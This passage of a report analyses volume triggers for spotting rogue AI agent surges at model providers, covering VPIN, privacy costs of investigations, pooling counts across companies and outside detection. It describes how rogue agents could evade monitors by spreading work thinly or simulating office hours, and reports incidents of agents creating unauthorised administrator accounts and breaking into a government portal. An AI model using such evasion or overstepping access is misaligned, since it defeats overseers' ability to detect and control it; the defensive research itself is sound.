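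Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and an analysis the three had never performed. They also argued that isolated earlier peaks were irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed above its 99 percent level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, answered that an hour before the crash the original version of VPIN was at only 95.3 percent, a level it had stayed above for at least an hour on 39 earlier days. A newer version was at 78.7 percent, and had stayed above that level for at least an hour on 131 earlier days.

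Part of this dispute is about what "99 percent" means, and a designer of a volume trigger could easily make the same mistake of confusing a share of readings with a share of days. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so the top 1 percent amounts to one reading every two days. Those readings may all fall on a handful of bad days, or they may be spread out so that the alarm goes off every other day. A percentile doesn't show which, so Andersen and Bondarenko counted days instead. The newer version passed its 99 percent level on 3.1 percent of days, or about eight trading days a year. It passed the 90 percent level suggested for a halt on 16.2 percent of days, or about 41 a year, and an exchange that halted trading that often would soon lose customers.

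In *Testing VPIN on Big Data*, Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2014) defended VPIN with data on 94 futures contracts over 66 months. They counted a run of high readings as one event and found fewer than 20 events per contract at the 99 percent level, or under four a year. After trying 16,000 combinations of settings, they reduced the average share of false alarms to 7 percent. The tuning mattered a great deal, since at the 90 percent level good settings produced about 40 events over the period and random settings about 140.

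The test behind the 7 percent figure was lenient. It counted an alarm as correct if the price swings that followed were larger than average, as they are on many ordinary afternoons. Andersen and Bondarenko object that searching through so many settings will tend to find those that make VPIN track price swings already under way, and large swings usually continue for a while. An AI provider that replays thousands of possible triggers on the same year of data runs the same risk. It should choose the settings on one part of the data, test them on another, and check whether its best trigger does any better than plain volume.

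VPIN performed poorly as a halt trigger in a larger test. *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers* (Abad, Massot and Pascual, 2017) examined 6,740 trading halts in 45 Spanish stocks over 12 years, all of them triggered by price. Depending on the settings, only 4.5 to 9.9 percent of these halts fell in periods that VPIN had flagged. Not every sharp price move comes from the danger VPIN measures, but the alarms weren't reliable signs of that danger either. VPIN usually passed its limit because volume had jumped abruptly in the previous five minutes. In the next five minutes, the gap between buying and selling prices, which should widen when firms withdraw, was exceptionally large in at most 14 percent of cases.

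The settings also changed which periods VPIN flagged. Dividing trading by volume instead of time preserved only 29 percent of the flagged events. VPIN measures imbalance as well as volume, so its failure doesn't prove that every volume trigger would fail. But researchers studying VPIN had years of detailed records from a central exchange, which is more than any AI provider has for its agents.

### Baselines that learn from the emergency

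A baseline that adapts to recent activity treats a slow emergency as normal. In the flash crash, the fund's program similarly mistook heavy trading, some of it its own, for a sign of a liquid market. The official report, quoted by FOW, warned against that inference.

Suppose the baseline moves a fraction a of the way toward the latest count every hour. If the count grows by a fraction g an hour, the gap between the two does not keep widening. It settles at

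gap = g / a.

If rogue agents make the total grow by 1 percent a day and the baseline has a memory of about one day (a = 1/24), the count stays about 1 percent above the baseline, which is only 0.2 standard deviations in the illustration. After 70 days, 30,000 of the platform's 60,000 agents are rogue, and the gap is still 1 percent. A limit of three standard deviations would almost never distinguish this from noise. The cumulative sum would trip about every eight days instead of every 39, but staff who found no sudden change behind these trips might conclude that h was too low and raise it.

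A longer memory widens the gap. With a 30-day memory, the gap would reach 30 percent and trip the trigger. But legitimate growth would trip it just as readily, and at a provider growing as fast as Anthropic did in early 2026, that growth is more than 1 percent a day. If the designer avoids this by fitting the forecast to the growth trend, the forecast will eventually include the rogue agents' growth too, and the gap will close completely.

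A trigger that relies on a long history can also miss recent changes. VPIN compares each reading with its own past readings. When Abad and colleagues started that history in 2002, VPIN missed many of the post-2008 trading halts that it flagged when the history started in December 2008. They concluded that VPIN needs regular restarts, and that deciding how often to restart it would be an extra problem for the authorities.

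One partial solution is to stop updating the baseline whenever the cumulative sum is well above zero, so that a suspected emergency doesn't raise the baseline. This helps with emergencies that develop over hours or a few days, but slower ones would never push the sum high enough to stop the updates. For those, the forecast should come from something that rogue agents don't affect. On an internal platform, that could be the list of jobs that employees have started. If 32,000 agents are running and those jobs account for 30,000, then 2,000 are unexplained, however slowly they arrived. A public service has no such list, because customers don't tell the provider how many agents they plan to run.

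## What monitoring activity costs in privacy

When a count jumps on a public service, staff have to find out why for themselves. Most of the loss of privacy happens during that investigation, since the count itself contains almost no information about any one customer.

### From totals to prompts

A provider has data at several levels of detail. The more detailed data explains more of a surge but also exposes more about customers.

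| Data | What staff can learn about a surge | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's total | That something has changed | Almost nothing about any customer |
| Totals by region, product or tool type | Whether it fits a launch, an outage or a craze | Little, unless a group has only a few customers |
| Counts per account | Which accounts are behind it | The size and growth of each customer's work |
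| Timing and sequence of one account's actions | Whether it looks like a loop, a scheduled job or a stolen key | Working hours, deadlines and habits |
| Prompts and outputs | What the work is for | Everything the customer wrote and received |

Suppose a small provider normally answers 20,000 calls an hour, and one Sunday night the total rises to 30,000. Totals by product show that nearly all the extra calls come from coding agents, and counts per account show that they come from 400 accounts, all opened that week. Each account sends calls in short bursts several minutes apart, so a loop or a flood of retries is unlikely. The account holders could be students with an assignment due on Monday, or a fraud ring building fake shops. To find out, staff would have to ask the account holders, though fraudsters would lie, or read the prompts.

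The total number of calls reveals nothing about individual users, but it also doesn't show why calls surged. If the provider reads the calls to find out, and the users turn out to be students, it has read the coursework of people who did nothing wrong.

The regional totals in the second row of the table can reveal private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models, counts information as private if it could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 people. A regional total fits that definition if one company makes most of the region's calls.

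Counts per account can also be sensitive. A law firm's calls might triple in the week before a merger, and a competitor or a share trader would like to know that. Providers already hold these counts for billing, so a volume trigger wouldn't create much new data, but more people would look at the data, and they would do so every hour instead of once a month.

### Adding noise to a count

A provider that shares its totals with a regulator, or with other companies that want to add theirs up, can hide individual accounts with differential privacy. It adds random noise to each figure, so that the published number would look much the same whether or not any particular account was in the data. Formally, for every account and every possible set of results,

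P(result with the account) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 1, no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with the account as without it.

For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is

the most that one account can add / ε.

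The provider therefore has to cap how much each account can add to the count. If an account counts for at most 10,000 calls an hour and ε is 1, the typical noise is 10,000 calls. The noise is the same size for any group, so it distorts a small group's count far more than a large group's.

| Group | Calls an hour | Typical noise | Noise as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service | 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |
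| One product | 1 million | 10,000 | 1% |
| A small group of accounts | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

The noise added to protect privacy would barely affect a trigger on the whole service. If forecasts of total calls are typically off by 5 percent, or 5 million calls, that error is 500 times larger than the noise. In the small group, noise alone would make the count appear to double in about 7 percent of hours, or more than once a day. The noise therefore interferes most with monitoring small groups, where a rogue cluster would otherwise be easiest to detect.

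The per-key cap can also leave most rogue calls uncounted when they are concentrated on one key. If 1,200 rogue agents each make 360 calls an hour, they make 432,000 in total. Spread evenly over 200 stolen keys, that is 2,160 calls per key, and all of them could count. On a single stolen key, at most 10,000 would count, and none would if the real customer had already used up the cap.

Publishing a figure every hour also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the epsilons add up. Twenty-four hourly figures at ε = 1 give ε = 24 for the day, which is hardly any protection for an account that is active all day. To keep ε at 1 for the whole day, each figure would need 24 times as much noise, or about 240,000 calls. That is only 0.24 percent of the total, but twelve times the size of the small group.

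Differential privacy is well suited to totals that a company shares with outsiders. It doesn't help much inside the company, where the billing system has the exact counts and investigators need to look at small groups.

### Clio and its exceptions

With Clio, software reads the conversations and staff see only summaries of groups of them. A small Claude model describes each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other identifying details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, and a larger model writes a title and short summary for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. Finally, a model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy but found it hard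 to apply to written descriptions.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it put 94 percent of them in the right category. On a second set, about harmful topics, it got 84 percent right, though some of those categories overlapped. To test privacy, they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, about 10 percent of which contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After Clio's first step the figure was about 1.5 percent, and a model that graded the final summaries found no such information. They estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider could easily afford one after every alarm.

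Clio has caught the kind of mass misuse that a volume trigger is also suited to catching. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff traced the pattern to a network of automated accounts and banned them. In another, heavy traffic from several accounts turned out to come from people reselling access to Claude.

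However, Anthropic switches off some protections when it uses Clio for safety. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. The reassuring privacy figures therefore don't describe how a provider would use Clio after an alarm. Anthropic had a good reason to drop the minimum group sizes, which hide small groups of attackers just as noise does. It also keeps secret how many groups Clio sorts conversations into, because attackers could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

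Some information may leak even with every protection on. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65 percent of the invented conversations they targeted, though the share fell when the copy processed more conversations. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has begun giving outside researchers access. In August 2026, the company reported that outside testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider attackers with the access and motives they have in mind.

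### Contracts that keep no content

Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. The provider generally still keeps usage counts. OpenAI removes customer content from its monitoring logs, but its documentation defines "system data" that includes usage statistics, billing information and other metadata without customer content. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may store content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether their contracts cover metadata and safety signals.

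A volume trigger would work as well for these customers as for any others. But after it tripped, staff could identify the account that caused the surge but not see what the account was doing. Clio wouldn't help, because Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such contracts from it.

OpenAI previewed a partial solution in August 2026. Its existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately and then discard the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a new scheme, Private Safety Processing, in which the content stays either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's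 staff can't see the content unless the customer shares it. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. The scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

These alerts would be useful to a volume trigger because OpenAI can count them. For example, if customers on such contracts normally produced 40 cyber alerts an hour and the number rose to 400, OpenAI would learn far more than it would from a jump in model calls, without anyone reading a prompt. But the alerts might come too late to confirm a halt within minutes. Snowflake, which helped OpenAI design the system, describes the reviews as offline. *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, in The Indian Express, also pointed out that OpenAI's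 announcement did not specify how it would handle false positives.

OpenAI can go further and withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to honest customers but also warns any who are dishonest. The withdrawal would also come too late to explain the surge that prompted it, because OpenAI would not have kept the earlier content.

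Anthropic's planned scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also leaves the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic runs the detection software, and the flags go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer therefore has to find people to deal with them. This arrangement makes sense when a thief is using the customer's keys, because the customer can quickly recognise work that isn't its own, but it works poorly when the customer is deliberately running the harmful agents, because the flags then go to the people responsible.

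### For and against routine inspection

Both schemes followed a dispute about data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to spot without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it needs some context over time to detect risks.

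Many business customers objected. Some are bound by rules that don't allow Anthropic employees to see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Others would have had to name Anthropic as a new holder of their clients' data and rewrite contracts. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, one of the models affected. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

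The same article raises broader privacy objections. A promise that no employee can see the data is weaker than a promise that no system can, since software has to read a conversation to scan it. Neither company has published exact criteria for what it treats as unsafe, so customers can't predict what will be flagged.

Data kept for one purpose can also be used for another. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it never had their data. Neither company has addressed whether a court order in a suit against the AI provider could cover logs on a customer's own servers.

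Software has to compare requests over time to catch some serious attacks. This safety argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish that the provider must store the requests or that its staff must read them, and both companies have now designed systems in which neither happens. It is still unknown whether those systems detect as much as ordinary retention does, since neither company has published an independent audit.

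### Opening content only after an alarm

One compromise is to keep the counts running all the time and allow deeper inspection only after an alarm, for a limited time and with a record of who looked at what. Anthropic's rules for its most capable models come close to this. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A log that reviewers can't alter records every access, and Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

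These rules restrict reading but not storage. Anthropic keeps everyone's content for 30 days in case an alarm goes off. A stricter version would store nothing until an alarm, but investigators would lose the beginning of the event. In the July incident at OpenAI, the alarm that finally stopped the runs went off 23 days after agents created the first unauthorised administrator accounts. A 30-day store would have covered that period, unlike a one-week store. On a public service, customers could keep the logs until an alarm, which would preserve the history without giving it to the provider.

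A volume alarm is a weak reason to read anyone's content, because it doesn't identify a suspect. If the rule permits inspection after any alarm without limiting its scope, a jump in total volume would open every account on the service to inspection. The alarm should give staff access only to the next level of detail, and only for the part of the service where the rise occurred. Staff would look at counts by product before counts by account, and at timing before prompts. They would need a second person's approval to open prompts, and access would expire after, say, 72 hours.

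The number of innocent people exposed then depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, a trigger with six false trips a year had about 120 of them for every real emergency it caught. Suppose staff narrow the surge to 20 accounts after each trip and open 50 conversations from each account. The table combines these invented figures with the shares of conversations that Tamkin and colleagues found to contain identifying information.

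| | One false alarm | A year of false alarms | For each real emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations opened | 1,000 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| With identifying information, if staff read the originals | 100 | 600 | 12,000 |
| With identifying information, if staff read a model's descriptions | 15 | 90 | 1,800 |

Having a model describe the conversations first cuts the exposure of personal data by 85 percent, based on consumer chats from late 2024. A business's agent sessions could easily contain more personal data, such as customer records.

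Requiring a content monitor to confirm each trip before anyone opens a conversation would reduce exposure much further. With the monitor assumed in the earlier example, staff would open about 2,700 conversations for each real emergency instead of 120,000. However, software would read everybody's content all the time. This arrangement should suit people who object mainly to human readers, but not those who object to the data existing at all because courts could demand it or hackers could steal it. Human readers are probably the more pressing concern for most customers, provided that the customers hold the logs themselves.

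Staff can sometimes clear an alarm without reading the content behind it. In one trial, Snowflake ran its detector of dangerous agent activity on about 6,000 sessions from employees who test its security. The detector at first found risky activity by every employee, but it raised no alerts once it took into account what they were authorised to do. Similarly, a provider could ask a customer whether a large job was planned before the provider reads any of the job's prompts. In another trial, on about 12,000 agent runs by engineers, the detector flagged three people. One case was real, and the other two were ordinary software development that looked like network mapping.

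The time limit needs to cover what staff have already opened. DeepLearning.AI's article says that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, so it could store data from a customer caught up in a false alarm about 24 times as long as data from one who was not. If an alarm proves false, the content should go back to its normal deletion date, or staff should delete it when they close the case. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a shared log format should settle from the start what a company logs, who can access the logs and how long the company keeps them. Those decisions would be much harder to make fairly during a halt, with customers cut off and managers pressing for an explanation.

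The record is most useful if someone outside the investigating team reads it. Once a year the provider could publish how many alarms led to inspections, how many accounts staff opened, and how many of those inspections found anything. If one type of alarm led to 120 inspections in a row that found nothing, the provider should stop accepting that alarm alone as grounds for reading prompts.

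## Combining counts when no one sees all providers

A provider can investigate only its own traffic, so it may dismiss its part of a surge spread across several companies. Adding up the companies' counts could help, but the firms that handle a model call see different parts of it, and some AI activity reaches none of them.

| Who is counting | What it can count | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
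| Developer serving its own models | Calls, tokens and accounts at its gateway | Calls to other companies' models |
| Cloud host that resells the model | Calls it answers, machines its customers rent | The same customers' calls elsewhere |
| Routing service | Calls it passes on to many providers | Calls that customers send directly |
| Tool operator | Tool invocations that reach its server | Which model the agent was using |
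| Network company | Connections and data sent to providers' addresses | The number of calls, and their encrypted content |

A software company that builds an agent into its product may run the same agent for hundreds of clients, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. Only the software company can see a pattern that runs across all the clients. To the model's developer, they may look like one very large customer.

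Evidence about a single agent can also be split between two parties. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga explains that the vendor of a hosted agent holds the record of the agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of the cloud accounts and software it acted on.

The table omits two kinds of activity. The first is what a developer's own researchers run, which only the developer can count. The July attack on Hugging Face began with this kind of activity. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has since announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, who might be able to see internal counts, depending on the access OpenAI gives them. The second is the use of open-weight models on private machines, which nobody counts.

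### One call, several counts

Adding up every company's figures would count some calls more than once. Suppose customers make 100 million calls an hour to one developer's models. They send 60 million straight to the developer and 25 million to a cloud host that runs the same models. The other 15 million go to a routing service, which forwards 10 million to the developer and 5 million to the host. The developer then counts 70 million, the host 30 million and the router 15 million, for a total of 115 million.

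A constant overcount would do little harm, because the baseline would include it. But the overcount can change when customers change route. If they moved 20 million direct calls to the router, and the router forwarded them all to the developer, the router's count would rise to 35 million. The total would rise by 17 percent to 135 million, although customers were making the same number of calls as before.

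To avoid this, only the company whose machines run the model counts the call. The developer then reports 70 million calls and the host 30 million, both before and after the move. The developer must leave out any usage that the host reports to it for billing.

Combined counts also need a rule for failed calls. A router may resend a call to a second provider when the first doesn't answer, which makes two attempts but only one answered call. Answered calls are the better count for a total across companies, though each provider still needs to watch attempts at its own gateway.

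Agent sessions are harder to add up because more than one company can count the same session. If an agent plans with one company's model and writes code with another's, each company would record a separate session. To spot the overlap, the companies would need a shared ID for the agent, which would also let them track a customer across services.

### Customers who switch during an outage

Suppose three providers, A, B and C, normally answer 400, 250 and 350 million calls an hour. A has an outage, and its customers switch to B and C.

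| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 40 | 25 | 35 | 100 |
| During the outage | 10 | 45 | 45 | 100 |
| Change | −75% | +80% | +29% | 0 |

If forecasts are typically off by 5 percent, B's count is 16 standard deviations above normal and C's is nearly six. Almost any volume trigger at either company would trip, but a trigger on the total would not. If a false halt at B then sent all of its customers to C, C would receive 90 units, more than two and a half times its normal load.

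In a real outage, some customers would wait instead of switching providers. If only half of the 30 displaced units moved, the total would drop to 85, and an emergency that added ten units would raise it to only 95. The forecast for the total therefore also has to fall during an outage, or the outage could hide an emergency.

B and C could learn about the outage from A's public status page without pooling counts. But the page doesn't show how many calls moved, and it doesn't cover other reasons customers switch, such as a price cut or a better model.

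### An emergency spread over three companies

Pooling could also reveal a rise too small for any one company to notice. Suppose rogue agents spread their work evenly, so that each provider's count rises by 6 percent, to 42.4, 26.5 and 37.1 units. With forecast errors of 5 percent, that rise is 1.2 standard deviations at each company, and a rise at least that large happens by chance in more than one hour in ten.

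The total rises by 6 units. The typical errors at the three companies are 2, 1.25 and 1.75 units. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error of the total is

√(2² + 1.25² + 1.75²) = 2.94 units.

The pooled score is therefore 6 / 2.94, or about 2.0 standard deviations.

That gain depends on the errors being independent, and they very likely aren't. A holiday, a viral app or a faulty update to a popular agent program would push all three counts the same way. Correlation measures this, and is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. The table shows how correlation affects the pooled score, and roughly how long the cumulative sum from the earlier example (k = 0.5, h = 5, checked hourly) would take to trip.

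| Correlation between companies' errors | Typical error of the total | Pooled score | Hours until the cumulative sum trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 8 |

If the companies' errors have a correlation of 1, the total is no better for detecting a surge than one company's count. Seven equally large companies would lift a 6 percent rise above three standard deviations if their errors were independent, but at a correlation of 0.5 the rise would never exceed 1.7 standard deviations, however many companies were added.

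Switching between providers has the opposite effect, because one company gains the calls that another loses, and the two errors cancel almost completely when the counts are pooled. Pooling is therefore probably more useful for preventing false halts during outages than for detecting emergencies that someone has spread thinly across providers.

An emergency would also have to be enormous to raise total calls by 6 percent, since the 1,200 rogue sessions in the earlier example raised the public service's total by only 0.024 percent. To catch smaller emergencies, companies should pool counts that are normally low, such as new accounts.

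### Adding up counts without revealing them

Hourly counts would show competitors how much business each company was winning or losing. Rivals that swap such figures may also run into competition law, which is generally more relaxed about totals that don't identify a company. Secure aggregation is a method that lets companies compute a total without showing anyone their own counts. With the three providers above, it works like this:

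1. A splits its count of 40 into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 999, say 312 and 875, and then chooses 853 as the third. The shares add up to 2,040, and everyone keeps only the last three digits of any sum, which leaves 40.
2. A keeps 312, sends 875 privately to B and sends 853 privately to C. B and C split their own counts in the same way.
3. Each company adds up the three shares it now holds and publishes the last three digits.
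4. Anyone can add the three published numbers and keep the last three digits. The result is the total.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 312 | 875 | 853 | 40 |
| B's count | 641 | 208 | 176 | 25 |
| C's count | 97 | 530 | 408 | 35 |
| Published | 50 | 613 | 437 | 100 |

B learns nothing about A's count from the 875 it receives, because A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 999 whatever its count was. The method gives the correct total as long as that total stays below 1,000, so a real system would use a much bigger range.

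A can subtract its own 40 from the total and learn that B and C had 60 between them, but not how many each had. If A and C shared their counts, they could work out that B had 25. No method that publishes the exact total can prevent this. The protection improves as more companies join, and with only two there would be none, because each could subtract its own count to get the other's.

The arithmetic is simple enough that the companies could repeat it every minute. They could also add up their forecasts in the same way and compare the total with the actual count. The method hides each company's numbers from the others, but the companies would still need to add noise to hide individual customers.

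The total is wrong if a company can't send its shares, and an outage at A could stop it from sending them just when B and C most need to know where their extra traffic came from. Some versions let the remaining companies finish the sum if one drops out partway, but the total will still lack any count that company never sent. The counting system should therefore run on separate machines from the service it counts.

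### False reports, definitions and tracing

Secure aggregation adds up whatever numbers the companies enter. In the spread-out emergency, A could understate its count by 14 percent, entering 36.4 units instead of 42.4. The total would then be exactly 100, erasing the whole signal, and B and C would see only random shares, not A's entry. A company might do this to avoid a costly halt. An auditor could later compare the company's entries with its billing records, which might deter cheating but would come too late for that emergency.

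Honest companies can also distort the total by counting different things. Suppose the three numbers count agent sessions, and B starts recording every subagent as a separate session. Its count doubles from 25 to 50, and the total jumps by 25 percent, more than eight times its typical error, but the method hides which company caused the jump. The companies therefore need a common definition of what they count and advance notice of any change to it. That definition may eventually come from NIST, the US standards agency. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging and information sharing should change for AI incidents, and that separate work could set common practices for tracing what AI systems do.

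Tracing a surge to its source is the hardest of these problems. A total of 106 shows that something rose, but not where. After an alarm, each company could say whether its own score was above 1, which would reveal much less than its count. In the outage, A would say no and the others would say yes. In the spread-out emergency, though, random errors would keep each company's score at or below 1 about 42 percent of the time. If those errors were independent, all three companies would say yes in only about one of every five hours.

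To find the accounts responsible, companies would have to compare details such as payment cards and network addresses with each other. Cryptographic methods can find the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest. They would help against a fraud ring that reuses its cards, but not against agents that use a different stolen key at each company.

A regulator that collected every company's count directly could trace surges much more easily and check the figures, but it would also hold a live record of the whole industry's business. Bollinger and colleagues warn that any body monitoring AI for loss of control would be a valuable target for spies and perhaps for AI systems trying to avoid detection.

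### Counting from outside

Outsiders might not need the companies' help if they could watch internet traffic. Bollinger and colleagues argue that an agent using a frontier model has to send every reasoning step to one of a few cloud providers. They call this chokepoint "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available". They interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security, open-source intelligence (research using publicly available information) and human rights investigation.

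The wording closely follows that of one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, and only four of the interviews dealt with infrastructure. The claim is also about where to look, and it gives little support for counting. Bollinger and colleagues write that so many developers now send calls to these providers that volume alone is not a reliable signal, and that anomalies show up only when their scale or timing is unusual.

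Even at the chokepoint, an observer would have trouble counting each provider's calls. Many calls can share one encrypted connection, and calls sent through a routing service go to the router's address first. If the agent and the model run in the same cloud, the traffic may never cross the public internet. Seeing the traffic also requires access to the network path, which most independent researchers don't have.

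Timing is weaker evidence still. Bollinger and colleagues give round-the-clock activity a low detection value because an agent can easily imitate human hours. They group sudden spikes in API calls with it as timing signs, which they rate as hard to detect reliably. Practitioners cited an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but they expected later agents to keep office hours and simulate lunch breaks. One security engineer said that, after years of trying to flag odd server or browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded". The experts preferred to look at what an agent produces, such as work far more thorough than the task required.

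Those judgements come from a small group, and nobody had tested them on a confirmed case of loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues concede that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The attack on Hugging Face the following month supports this point, because OpenAI's agents presumably reached the company's models over internal connections that no outsider could watch.

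Open-weight models are a more basic problem for the chokepoint claim, though several interviewees doubted that local models would pose much of a threat soon. One software engineer called models that run on hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart", and the cybersecurity director said that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen graphics processors.

Many machines fall between a cheap home computer and a sixteen-processor server in computing power. In the self-copying experiment described earlier, each copy needed only one data-centre processor, and none had to call a provider. So the claim holds for agents that depend on a closed frontier model, but it fails for self-copying agents that don't, which are one of the emergencies a volume trigger would most need to catch.

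Bollinger and colleagues accept that agents running entirely on local machines leave almost no outside trace. They cite a count of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories offering models modified to weaken their safety training, with 43.1 million downloads in total. The modified models complied with 80 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for the originals. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times or run one copy for years, but no better count is available.

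US agencies have noticed this gap. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies' October guidance for developers names copied model weights and unmonitored model use as particular concerns. Barnett and colleagues expect it to be very hard to prevent people from using models that are already public, and they consider monitoring through software or special chip features far from ready.

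Bollinger and colleagues propose a shared database to which people would volunteer logs from their local agents. The database would help researchers learn what normal use looks like. They recognise that malicious operators wouldn't contribute.

### Who receives live counts

Public information as of early December 2026 suggests that no industry body, government or international channel receives live activity counts, though companies could be sharing them privately. The arrangements that officials and companies have announced cover incidents, which someone has to recognise before they can be reported.

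On 9 October, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the US administration had acted after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. In one of them, a model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. A week later, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, set out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity and notifying the government, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Hoefer notes that the agencies also want reports of near-misses. These would give them earlier warning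 than reports of actual harm, but still not a regular count.

The companies that signed the White House accord on AI safety have agreed to further steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The steps it lists do not include sharing activity counts. If companies pooled their counts, the auditors would be well placed to check for false reports.

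Other governments are asking for incident reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Singapore wants details immediately, while OpenAI has promised prompt notice but no deadline. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health statistics portal in June, and OpenAI found out in August while reviewing 50 petabytes of data. It told Australia on 10 September. A volume trigger has to work within minutes or hours, so reports that arrive months later are too late to set it off, though they can improve its design.

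Existing laws do little to fill the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials considered the Hugging Face attack below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI notified the European Union. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. But Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that leading companies in both countries don't yet give their governments the information the channel would need, and that no US federal law requires them to report safety incidents.

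Companies may find an hourly count easier to share than an incident report because the count contains no admissions. Hoefer warns that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. But an intelligence practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought voluntary sharing of AI safety data was "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic route.

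The new US channels could start by sharing the times at which each company's own volume alarm went off, which is simpler than sharing counts. If three companies each had 12 false alarms a year at random hours, two alarms would fall in the same hour only about once in 20 years. Launches and outages that affect several companies would make such coincidences much more common. The method would also be slow to catch the spread-out emergency described above. If each company's alarm were set at three standard deviations above normal and its count were only 1.2 standard deviations above normal, it would take about eleven days on average for two alarms to go off in the same hour.

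## What should happen when a counter trips

When a count passes its limit, staff usually don't yet know why. The response should therefore begin with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, and move to more disruptive ones only as evidence builds. The table lists seven steps, roughly from least to most disruptive, with estimated speeds.

| Action | Speed | What it stops | What it breaks | How to undo it |
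|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page a person | Seconds to send, minutes to get an answer | Nothing by itself | Somebody's night | Nothing to undo |
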